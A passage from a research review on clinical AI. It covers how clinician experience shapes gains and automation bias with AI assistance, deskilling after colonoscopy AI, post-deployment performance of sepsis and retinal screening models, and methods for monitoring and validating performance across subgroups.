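The pattern doesn't hold for every task. In a meta-analysis of 3D mammography, *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, AI assistance did not significantly improve the performance of junior or senior radiologists. An abstract in *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* describes a randomized colonoscopy trial with 1,373 participants, in which AI did not help doctors find more adenomas, the most common precancerous growths. AI did help doctors who had done fewer than 10,000 colonoscopies find more sessile serrated lesions, which are flatter and easier to miss. Doctors with 5,000 to 9,999 colonoscopies, who would count as experts by most studies'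 definitions and so be expected to gain least, found these lesions in 11.9% of patients with AI and 3.6% without.

### Why a group average says little about one reader

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) ran the largest test of experience as a predictor, reported in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*. They had 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 cases and estimate the probability of each of 15 findings, with and without the AI's estimates. The main measure was absolute error, the distance between the radiologist's probability and the reference probability on a 0-to-100 scale. Without AI, radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points.

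Yu and colleagues tried to use years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to predict how much each radiologist would improve with AI. The radiologists predicted to gain more improved by 0.07 points, and those predicted to gain less improved by 0.09. None of the three characteristics predicted improvement alone either, and the results were similar for AUROC. Yet AI did seem to affect the radiologists differently. After a correction for noise, the half with the better results improved by 0.47 points on average and the other half got worse by 0.36.

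Experience could still matter. If the two predicted groups' estimates are independent, the data are compatible with a difference of about 0.4 points between them, half the gap between the radiologists who did best and worst with AI. The participants were also all radiologists, whereas the junior clinicians in the fracture studies included interns and emergency doctors. Experience may predict who benefits from AI when readers range from interns to specialists, even if it doesn't among radiologists.

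Juniors can gain more from AI than seniors on average even when experience predicts individual gains poorly. Suppose juniors gain 21 points on average and seniors 10, as in the fracture studies, and that individual gains within each group have a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure). A randomly chosen senior would gain more than a randomly chosen junior 30% of the time. AI would make 8% of juniors and 25% of seniors worse. If the groups were equally large, experience would account for only about 12% of the variation in gains. A hospital that gave the software only to juniors would do better than one that chose users at random, but it would still be wrong about many users.

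Real results also overlap between experience groups. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. With AI, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% among the seven doctors who had done 1,000 colonoscopies or fewer, and went from 28.3% to 26.7% among the six more experienced doctors. The difference between the groups' changes is unlikely to be due to chance (*P* ≈ 0.01, calculated from the published odds ratios). All seven inexperienced doctors improved, by 1 to 14 percentage points, while the experienced doctors' changes ranged from −8 to +8. But the most improved experienced doctor gained more than four of the seven inexperienced doctors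 did. With about 100 colonoscopies per phase, each doctor's change has a margin of error of about 13 points, so these individual results are mostly noise.

The inexperienced doctors also had the higher detection rate before anyone used AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may inspect the bowel more carefully or overestimate polyp size. Either way, years of practice are only a rough measure of skill.

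Investigators can instead measure skill directly, but if they sort readers by their unassisted scores and then compare those same scores with the assisted ones, regression to the mean (section 3) will make the worst readers appear to gain most even if the AI does nothing. Yu and colleagues demonstrated this on their own data. When they used the same cases to measure skill and improvement, less accurate radiologists gained significantly more, but the relationship was no longer significant when they used separate cases for each.

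The same problem may explain a result in *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model*, where AI significantly helped a radiologist with 26 years of experience but not another who had 15 years of experience and a better unassisted score. Grouping readers by years of practice avoids it, since investigators know those years before anyone reads a case.

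### Who follows wrong suggestions

In the study by Yu and colleagues, the AI's accuracy on a case affected radiologists' errors much more than their background did. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' errors fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was off by more than 80 points, their errors grew by 16.8 points. Following an AI's wrong suggestion despite contrary evidence is called automation bias.

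Experience seems to offer some protection against being misled. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested nine radiologists on 20 scans of the brain's arteries. They chose ten scans because commercial software had marked a harmless feature on them as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. The three least experienced readers were trainees with a year or less in neuroradiology.

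| Readers | Judged the marked spot certainly normal, without AI | The same, with AI | Sensitivity per aneurysm, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 | 69%, 100% |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 97%, 97% |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 | 94%, 97% |

The software helped and misled inexperienced readers the most. Whether it benefits them overall depends on how often it is wrong, which this study can't show because the investigators chose half the scans because they had false marks.

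A hospital could estimate the effect of AI by combining these readers' behaviour with its own counts of aneurysms and false marks. In 30 readings with a false mark, inexperienced readers recommended follow-up MRI 21 times, compared with nine times without AI. That is 40 extra scans per 100 false marks. Suppose 2% of 1,000 patients have an aneurysm. At the sensitivities in the table, AI would help these readers find about six more. If the software falsely marked 5% of the healthy patients, the readers would recommend about 20 more unnecessary MRIs. If it marked 25%, perhaps because of an unfamiliar scanner, they would recommend about 100 more. These figures come from three readers and ten false marks, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than for predicting a hospital's results.

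Other experiments also found that wrong AI advice misleads less experienced readers more. In a randomized mammography experiment summarized in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, some of the suggestions given to readers were deliberately wrong. Accuracy was about 80% when the advice was right. When it was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% for inexperienced readers, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong output reduced accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' accuracy on malignant breast cases but did not affect residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation.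 A few months of relevant training may therefore matter more than total years of experience.

Experienced users have a different weakness, in that they can fail to benefit from correct AI suggestions. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of precancerous changes in the gullet, experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it. Non-experts were more likely to correct a mistake when the AI was right. A row that shows only how users respond to wrong suggestions would leave out these results.

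### When the user produces the image

A radiologist usually receives a finished image, but an ultrasound operator makes one by moving a probe over the patient. Small changes in the probe's position, angle and pressure can hide an organ or create misleading patterns. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Huh and Park, 2026) argues that novices' main problem is often getting a usable image at all, and no expert or algorithm can recover what the probe did not capture.

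Some AI systems address this by guiding the operator. They recognize the current view, give instructions for moving the probe, and save the image when it is good enough. Huh and Park reviewed 31 studies of guidance, automated quality checks and online teaching. The trials of guidance suggest that novices can obtain adequate images after brief training, most convincingly for a limited set of heart views. In these trials, experts usually judge the images without knowing who took them.

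An adequate image does not guarantee a correct diagnosis, and the results depend on the patients, the device and the amount of training. Few studies checked whether guidance works on other devices, at other sites or in patients with different builds. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong suggestions during scanning.

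Scoring a diagnostic model only on adequate images can hide differences between patients, as the quality filters in section 1 can. Suppose a model detects 90% of heart failure whenever the image is adequate, and novices get adequate images in 80% of thin patients and 50% of obese ones. A table restricted to adequate images would show 90% sensitivity for both groups. But of all the patients with heart failure whom the novices tried to scan, the model would detect 72% of the thin ones and 45% of the obese ones. Experts might get adequate images in nearly everyone, so a validation with experts would miss this gap even if it counted every patient. The table should therefore report how many attempted scans produced an adequate image for each combination of operator skill and patient group.

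### Skills that change after months of use

A colonoscopist also controls the model's input, because AI can't mark a polyp behind a fold that the doctor never exposed. If using AI gradually changes how doctors search, the users become a source of distribution shift. A reader study with users who are new to the software can't detect this shift.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for such a change at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether it was used. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share of colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies,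 and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected.

The decline is fairly well established, but its cause isn't. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. He also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill within three months, though they might change their habits. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They adjusted for patients' age and sex but couldn't adjust for everything that changed.

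With AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, no better than the 28.4% they had achieved before they had AI. This suggests another cause, since busier schedules or different patients could have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues argue instead that if AI does weaken unassisted skills, trials run after its introduction exaggerate its benefit. In this case, such a trial would show a three-point gain over unassisted colonoscopy, although patients were no better off than before.

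van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that doctors may simply redirect their attention to tasks that AI doesn't perform, which is harmful only if nobody maintains the skills needed when it fails. They recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it switched off. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses rather than reach firm conclusions.

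The Norwegian trial found no such decline. The experienced group's detection rate went from 28.3% at the start to 27.2% after doctors stopped using AI, and the inexperienced group's went from 31.9% to 36.3%. But the experienced group's interval is still consistent with a drop of about five points, and the Norwegian and Polish results don't differ significantly (*P* ≈ 0.07). The studies also tested doctors under different conditions. Pedersen and colleagues tested them after AI had been removed altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A temporary loss of vigilance could explain both results.

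A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues found unassisted detection did not decline either. However, a letter about it, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), notes that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. The letter suggests AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. This comparison was not randomized, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the study did not record.

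### What experience can forecast outside the study

Radiologists' readings also depend on how common the disease is. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, had three radiologists read 758 Swedish screening mammograms, half from women with cancer, first without AI and later with it. The researchers could compare these readings with the decisions other radiologists had made on the same images in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

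| Who judged the mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in ordinary screening, without AI | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The study radiologists recalled far more women, probably because they noticed how many of the images showed cancer. The lack of earlier images and patient histories may also have contributed. AI then moved the radiologists towards its own balance of sensitivity and specificity, which reduced their sensitivity in the study. In ordinary screening, where radiologists start from a sensitivity of 61%, the same shift towards the AI's balance would increase it. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did not test this, but if it is right, the reader study would have predicted the wrong direction for AI's effect on missed cancers. Grouping the readers by experience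 would not have revealed this error, because cancer prevalence was the same for all of them.

Time pressure could matter as much. Kim and colleagues found that AI reduced average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds per scan, and that inexperienced readers saved the most time. A hospital might use the saved time to assign more scans, and hurried readers may check the AI's marks less carefully. Neither study varied how much time its readers had. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, studies of colonoscopy in routine practice have sometimes found smaller benefits from AI than randomized trials did.

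Years of experience are therefore most useful for predicting who will be misled more by wrong suggestions. In several experiments on different tasks, less experienced readers were misled more, so a hospital has good reason to supervise trainees more closely when it introduces new software. Experience is less useful for predicting who will gain more, because that varies with the task and with where investigators draw the line between junior and senior. The size of a gain or loss is unlikely to carry over to a setting with different cases, prevalence or workload.

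For decisions about individual users, Yu and colleagues recommend measuring each radiologist's response to the AI on cases that resemble the local patients. Showing that AI raises one reader's sensitivity from 80% to 90% would take about 110 diseased cases, each read twice, by the calculation for paired scans in section 5. Few hospitals will test every user this way, but they could test a department as a whole, provided the mix of cases is realistic, and repeat the test after some months of use.

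## Observation of deployed systems

The most direct test of whether a subgroup table predicts failure is to compare a table published before release with the same program's results in routine care, but nobody appears to have published that comparison. In the closest cases, demographic groups differed little in how well the program ranked or detected disease, or differed in line with how common the disease was. The larger problems came from how hospitals defined the disease, patients the program never scored, and conditions in the clinic, none of which a table by age, sex and race covers.

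### What a direct test would need

A direct test needs four things:

- a subgroup table that the manufacturer published before release
- results for the same subgroups in routine use
- the same metric at the same threshold
- verified outcomes, including for patients whom the program cleared

No published study appears to have all four. Most lack the first, because few manufacturers publish subgroup results. The NHS mammography study in section 5 came close for one row, the newer Hologic machine, but it had no follow-up diagnoses for the London women.

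### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model in 2018 that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and can alert staff when the score is high. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations and reported an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than the developer's figure. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic disputed the study, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers, quoted in IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong,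 but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two later evaluations that support this explanation. One team defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and got an AUROC of 0.83. Another used clinical criteria and got 0.62, which fell to 0.47, worse than chance, when they counted only scores from before treatment began. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent predictive ability came from decisions doctors had already made. A subgroup table would not have revealed either problem to hospitals, because every row would have used the same codes and timing.

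Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tracked its performance over 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays at four US health systems, starting when each system began using it. They compared the health systems at whatever threshold gave a sensitivity of 60%. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

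| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Sepsis that began in the emergency department | Septic cases left out for lack of a usable score | Sensitivity if those count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 39% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 44% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 72% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 60% | 20% | 48% |

Epic had told the researchers in an online meeting that AUROCs at its own three validation sites ranged from 0.83 to 0.86. Those figures predicted the overall level reasonably well, but a hospital could not tell from them whether to expect 0.82 or 0.92, or which threshold to use.

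Some cases go unscored because the model is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. Staff probably already suspected infection in many of these patients, so an alert might have added little. Still, a hospital that expects the model to catch 60% of its septic patients will find that it catches fewer.

Wong and colleagues also audited the model by age, sex, race and ethnicity. AUROC varied with the rate of sepsis in each group, with no large exceptions. This is the best evidence that the second version treats demographic groups alike in live use, but the audit did not measure sensitivity at the alert threshold, where section 4 found most race gaps. Some groups were also small. Michigan had 32 septic encounters among Asian patients, so the AUROC of 0.82 for that group has a margin of error of about 0.09.

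### How the definition of sepsis reorders the subgroups

In 2024, Dutta and colleagues ran the second version at nine Massachusetts hospitals without showing its scores to clinicians, so alerts could not have influenced care. They evaluated the model against three official definitions of sepsis. Researchers mostly use Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Hospitals report their quality of care under SEP-1, and the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE) is a stricter definition for public health surveillance. The table gives AUROCs.

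| Patients | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | ASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Seen in the emergency department and not admitted | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Admitted from the emergency department | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Admitted directly | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Admitted after planned surgery | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

Among the three groups of admitted patients, the model's AUROC was highest for surgical patients under SEP-1 and lowest for them under ASE. The model and the patients were the same, yet the intervals don't overlap (0.88 to 0.94 under SEP-1 and 0.55 to 0.64 under ASE). A hospital that validated the model under SEP-1 and monitored it under ASE would report a large drop in AUROC for surgical patients caused only by the change in definition. Differences by race and sex were more consistent. White patients had the lowest AUROC of any racial group under all three definitions,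 and women's was equal to or slightly above men's.

The overall AUROC overstates the model's performance for the reason given in section 2. Under Sepsis-3, about half of the comparisons behind the AUROC of 0.89 pair a septic patient admitted from the emergency department with a patient who went home without sepsis, and such patients are easy to tell apart. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

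When Dutta and colleagues measured how well each score predicted sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Someone with those results could have guessed in advance that the model would do worse in Michigan and Oregon, where less of the sepsis began in the emergency department. The results by hospital type, 0.88 for academic hospitals and 0.90 for community hospitals, would have suggested the right direction but too small a difference. These forecasts are made in hindsight, and each health system had trained its own version of the model. But if the Massachusetts hospitals now turn the alerts on and repeat the analysis, they will have something close to a direct test of whether subgroup results predict later performance.

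### Photographs that never receive a grade

Google's Automated Retinal Disease Assessment (ARDA) examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Before nurses in Thai clinics used it, researchers tested it on 7,517 patients from the national screening programme. In that test, it had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 95.6% for moderate or worse disease.

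Emma Beede and colleagues then observed the program at 11 Thai clinics and published a field study in 2020. The program rejected about 21% of the first 1,838 photographs as unreadable, partly because nurses had to take them in poorly lit rooms. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist elsewhere, even if their eyes were healthy. These rejections don't lower the program's sensitivity or specificity, because a rejected photograph has no grade to compare with the correct one. Breaking down the results by age or sex could not have revealed the problem either, because it depended on the room where the photograph was taken.

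A later prospective study of 7,651 Thai patients reported a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4%. These figures are for detecting sight-threatening disease rather than moderate or worse disease, so the lower sensitivity does not show a decline.

ARDA remained accurate in southern India, where it has screened more than 600,000 people. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites and had ophthalmologists grade one photograph from each. For severe disease, sensitivity was 97.0% and specificity 96.4%. The program graded four eyes with severe disease as moderate, which was still enough for all four patients to get a referral. Many of the researchers work for Google. They kept only photographs on which all three graders agreed, which may have removed some hard cases.

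The program rejected 20.9% of the photographs, while the ophthalmologists rejected 13.1%. The program rejected 32.5% of photographs from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. A table of sensitivity and specificity would omit this large gap between recorded subgroups.

Rejected photographs also affect the reported sensitivity. The ophthalmologists found severe disease in 146 eyes, but a sensitivity of 97.0% with the published interval fits 130 detected out of 134. The software had therefore probably rejected about 12 of the 146 as unreadable. If those count as failures, as the FDA suggests for quality filters, sensitivity falls to 89%. In this screening programme, patients with unreadable photographs were also referred, so the rejections led to extra appointments rather than missed disease. Where patients can't easily reach a specialist, such rejections would mean disease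 is missed.

*Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) also describes missing and low-quality images as a challenge for retinal screening in practice, so the problem affects more than one product.

### A case where sensitivity held in every subgroup

DAIRET, a retinal program, provides one of the few sets of subgroup results from routine care. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) reports that DAIRET detected every patient who needed a referral, whatever their age, sex, type of diabetes or years with the disease. Some subgroups contained very few such patients, so the confidence intervals there are wide.

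False alarms varied more between patient groups. The program flagged one in three patients under 65 and one in two of those with type 1 diabetes, partly because it misclassified reflections in young eyes as disease. A clinic that saw only sensitivity figures would have expected the program to perform equally well for everyone, but specificity by age might have helped it anticipate the extra referrals. The study took place at a single centre and relied on one ophthalmologist's diagnoses.

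*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) covers testing before and after deployment, which a direct test of whether subgroup validation predicts failure would need. Researchers tested several programs on 250 people in northern India, then used the best one on 343 patients at a health centre. But if 10% of those patients had sight-threatening disease, as in the sample from southern India, there would be only about 17 affected patients of each sex to compare.

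### What caused the failures

The table sorts the clearest cases by cause. It includes two mammography programs from section 5, although neither was affecting patient care at the time.

| Cause | Case | Could a subgroup row have warned of it? |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded subgroup was already weak | Google's mammography program recalled too many women on a newer Hologic machine | Yes, a row for the exact machine model |
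| A recorded subgroup weakened later | Mia's recall rate roughly tripled when the same machine's software changed | No, a row from the old software would have been too optimistic |
| No record marked the subgroup | ARDA rejected photographs from poorly lit Thai clinics | No, but a count of rejections at each clinic would have |
| Workflow or outcome definition differed for everyone | Epic's first model did worse against clinical criteria for sepsis than against billing codes | No |

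Some cases could go in more than one row. ARDA's trouble with patients over 60 was probably present before release, which would put it in the first row, but a manufacturer would have known only if it had counted rejections by age. The weaker performance of Epic's second version on wards and in intensive care may belong there too. There are too few cases to tell how common each cause is.

### Outcomes that nobody checked

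In routine care, doctors mostly investigate the patients the program flags. They rarely learn about disease in those it clears, so its sensitivity looks higher than it is. Statisticians call this verification bias.

Suppose 100 patients in a screening programme have a disease and the AI system flags 80 of them. Doctors examine everyone it flags but only 10% of those it clears, so they find two of the 20 missed cases. Sensitivity appears to be 80/82, or 98%, when it is really 80%.

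The bias can also create an apparent gap between subgroups. If half of the older patients whom the program clears have an eye examination anyway, doctors will find 10 of the 20 missed cases in that group, and the program's sensitivity will appear to be 80/90, or 89%. The program will appear less sensitive in older patients because doctors checked them more thoroughly, even though it misses the same share of disease in both groups.

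If doctors examine a random 10% of the patients the program cleared, analysts can correct the bias from leaving the rest unexamined by counting each examined patient as ten. The resulting estimate is unbiased but imprecise. Two missed cases in a 10% sample are compatible with about two to 72 in total, so sensitivity could be between 53% and 97%. Brant and colleagues avoided the bias by sampling from all patients, regardless of the program's decision.

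The problem is harder for sepsis, because the definition depends on what staff do. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. Someone with sepsis whom nobody treated counts as not having it, and a low score from the model counts as correct. If staff overlook sepsis more often in one group, the model will look better in that group than it is. An alert can also prompt the culture and antibiotics that are later used to confirm the alert. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, and staff had already been receiving alerts from the first version, so the effect was probably modest.

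### Treatment that makes a correct alert look wrong

Successful treatment can make a model look less accurate than it is. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event, the alert looks like a false alarm in the records. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and positive predictive value (PPV) about 65% below, although the model had not changed.

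Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless someone intervenes. The model flags 70 of them and 130 others. Staff treat the flagged patients and prevent deterioration in half of the 70. The records then show that 65 patients deteriorated, 35 flagged and 30 unflagged. Sensitivity appears to be 35/65, or 54%, instead of 70%, and PPV appears to be 17.5% instead of 35%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, is correct because the alerts did not change those patients' care.

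Ansari and colleagues correct the figures by adding back the prevented events:

true sensitivity = 1 − missed events / (observed events + prevented events)

true PPV = (observed events in flagged patients + prevented events) / flagged patients

In the example, these give 1 − 30/(65 + 35) = 70% and (35 + 35)/200 = 35%. Nobody can count prevented events directly, so the method estimates them as the number that treatment prevented after the model's release minus the number it prevented before. This requires a good estimate of how well the treatment works. The method also assumes that the model affects care only through its alerts and makes one prediction per patient, whereas Epic's model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The evidence for the method so far comes from simulations.

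Differences in treatment can distort subgroup comparisons. Suppose a second group of patients is identical, but its wards are short of staff and prevent only 10% of the flagged events. Measured sensitivity there will be 63/93, or 68%, against 54% in the first group. A monitoring table would make the model appear to fail the first group, even though those patients benefited more. Correcting this would require a separate estimate of the treatment's effect in each group.

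Hospitals could avoid the problem by withholding alerts from a random sample of patients, but once alerts are part of normal care, this may put those patients at risk. Retraining on affected data can make things worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) warns that clinicians' responses to predictions distort later outcomes. A model trained on such records may underestimate the risk to patients like those whom the earlier model's alerts helped to save.

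Sepsis alerts make the model look better when they prompt tests and worse when they prevent organ damage. The second version's AUROC in Massachusetts, where nobody saw the scores, was within the range that Wong and colleagues found with live alerts. This suggests that neither effect was very large, but differences between the hospitals could hide a moderate one.

### Which results get published

Researchers who find a failure in a widely used product can publish it in a leading journal, while a hospital that checks a model and finds nothing wrong has little reason to write it up. The published cases therefore probably exaggerate how often deployed systems fail. Manufacturers have the opposite incentive, since good results help sales and they can leave bad ones unpublished.

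Most deployments produce no public results of either kind. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using its second sepsis model, but the two studies above cover fewer than 20. Brant and colleagues believed in 2025 that theirs was the first large report on an authorized eye-disease program after release. Lunde counted only three FDA-cleared devices, out of 1,357, with trials of patient outcomes. The published cases can show that a kind of failure happens, but not how often it happens or how often a subgroup table would have predicted it.

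### The ECRI and FDA monitoring effort

A new US programme may produce more systematic evidence. The FDA has contracted ECRI, a non-profit organization that evaluates medical devices, to monitor how AI devices perform in hospitals. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described the contract at a conference on 18 November 2026, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI (2026) formally announced it on 3 December. Schabacker did not give a timetable, the contract's value or the names of any hospitals.

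Participating hospitals will form a Clinical AI Advisory Group and supply 12 months of data from routine use. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027 and plans public dashboards and evaluation reports, according to Yesil (2026), *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*. ECRI will also test some devices in its own laboratory, according to a Taiwanese news report, 康 (2026), *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*.

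ECRI has not announced whether it will collect results by subgroup, but there are some signs that it might. According to the Taiwanese report, the dashboards should help users notice possible bias, and Schabacker mentioned at the conference that performance can vary with skin colour. HIT Consultant reported that ECRI has also called for mandatory proof that devices are accurate across diverse populations, citing the history of pulse oximeters, which clip to a finger and measure blood oxygen.

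ECRI has also extended its network for reporting device problems to cover AI. Such reports can reveal an unexpected hazard, but they can't provide subgroup scores, because nobody knows how many similar patients the device handled correctly. The American Hospital Association (AHA) pointed out in a letter to the FDA that the agency's own reporting tool has categories only for malfunctions, injury and death, and suggested adding one for differences between the training data and the patients a hospital serves.

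Some subgroup data would be easy to collect. Without needing any diagnoses, hospitals could report the recall counts described in section 5 and the number of patients for whom a device returned no score, both by age, sex and machine. Counting unscored patients would have revealed the rejected photographs of older patients in India. Measuring sensitivity by subgroup would take far more work, because hospitals would have to verify a large random sample of cleared patients. To turn the programme into a direct test, ECRI would also need each manufacturer's original subgroup table and would have to use the same definitions and thresholds.

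## Methods meant to forecast subgroup failure better

Researchers have proposed several methods that go beyond the ordinary subgroup table. Before release, a manufacturer can test the model on hospitals or years held out from training, but this reveals only the kinds of change already present in its data. A new hospital can use patients' inputs without diagnoses to detect that something has changed, but not to determine whether the model now makes more mistakes. Confirmed diagnoses from that hospital can answer that question, but by the time there are enough of them, the hospital is measuring failures that have already happened.

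### Holding out hospitals and years

In ordinary internal validation, the analyst picks test patients at random, so the model has trained on other patients from the same hospitals and years. Holding out a whole hospital, or all patients seen after a certain date, imitates real deployment more closely.

In *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023), Zhou, Chen and Lipton used eight datasets, including cancer registries, intensive care records and the Boston chest X-rays. For each possible date, they trained a model on data up to that date and tested it on every later period. AUROCs from random splits were mostly higher than those of any model that developers could have built at the time.

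AUROC was fairly stable over time in the datasets on intensive care, liver transplant candidates and chest X-rays. In the lung cancer registry, however, many models suddenly got worse in 2003, when the registry dropped a set of fields on tumour extent that it had introduced in 1988. Models whose training data included years before 1988 avoided the drop, probably because they had learned to predict without those fields.

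Holding out later years also changed which model looked best. Neural networks did at least as well as any other model on breast, colon and lung cancer when the data were split at random, but when the models were tested on later years, simple logistic regression overtook them after about 30 years for breast cancer, 5 for colon cancer and 4 for lung cancer.

These results are for overall AUROC, but a manufacturer could do the same for each row of a subgroup table. How much a subgroup's score varies between held-out hospitals gives a rough forecast for the next one. If *k* hospitals have an average score of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, the 95% range for a new hospital is

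*m* ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*)

where *t* is a standard multiplier that depends on *k*. Suppose a model's sensitivity for women is 80%, 84%, 86%, 88% and 92% at five held-out hospitals. The average is 86%, *s* is 4.5 points and *t* is 2.78, so the range for a sixth hospital is 72% to almost 100%. With 20 hospitals and the same average and spread, it would be 76% to 96%. The formula assumes that the new hospital is a typical member of the same population of hospitals.

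*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) presents free software that automates such comparisons. The software trains a model on each hospital's or period's data, tests it on the others and displays the scores as a grid. It also measures how much each hospital's data differ from the rest. However, it trains its own tree-based models, so the grid shows between which hospitals that type of model transfers poorly, but not how well a particular product will perform.

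Hold-outs can't show the effect of something absent from the data. If every hospital in the data uses scanners from the same three makers, no hold-out can show how a model will perform on a fourth maker's images. The analyst can hold out each known maker in turn to measure how poorly the model performs on unfamiliar scanners, but it may perform even worse on the fourth maker's.

### Sorting patients by similarity to the development data

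AI systems seem to perform worse outside the places where they were developed. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) reviewed 171 studies of systems in clinical use. Average accuracy was 82.9% in the country or city of development and 74.1% elsewhere. The two averages come from different studies of different systems, so harder tasks could explain some of the drop. But clinicians' accuracy was almost the same in both settings (77.3% and 76.3%), which makes that less likely. A hospital can't tell from this comparison how large a drop to expect, or for which patients.

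Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, measure distance for each patient instead:

1. The developer trains an autoencoder on the development data. This is a network that compresses each patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original.
2. The new hospital runs its own patients through the autoencoder. A large reconstruction error means that a patient is unlike those in the development data.
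3. The analyst calls a patient dissimilar if the error exceeds that of 90% of development patients.
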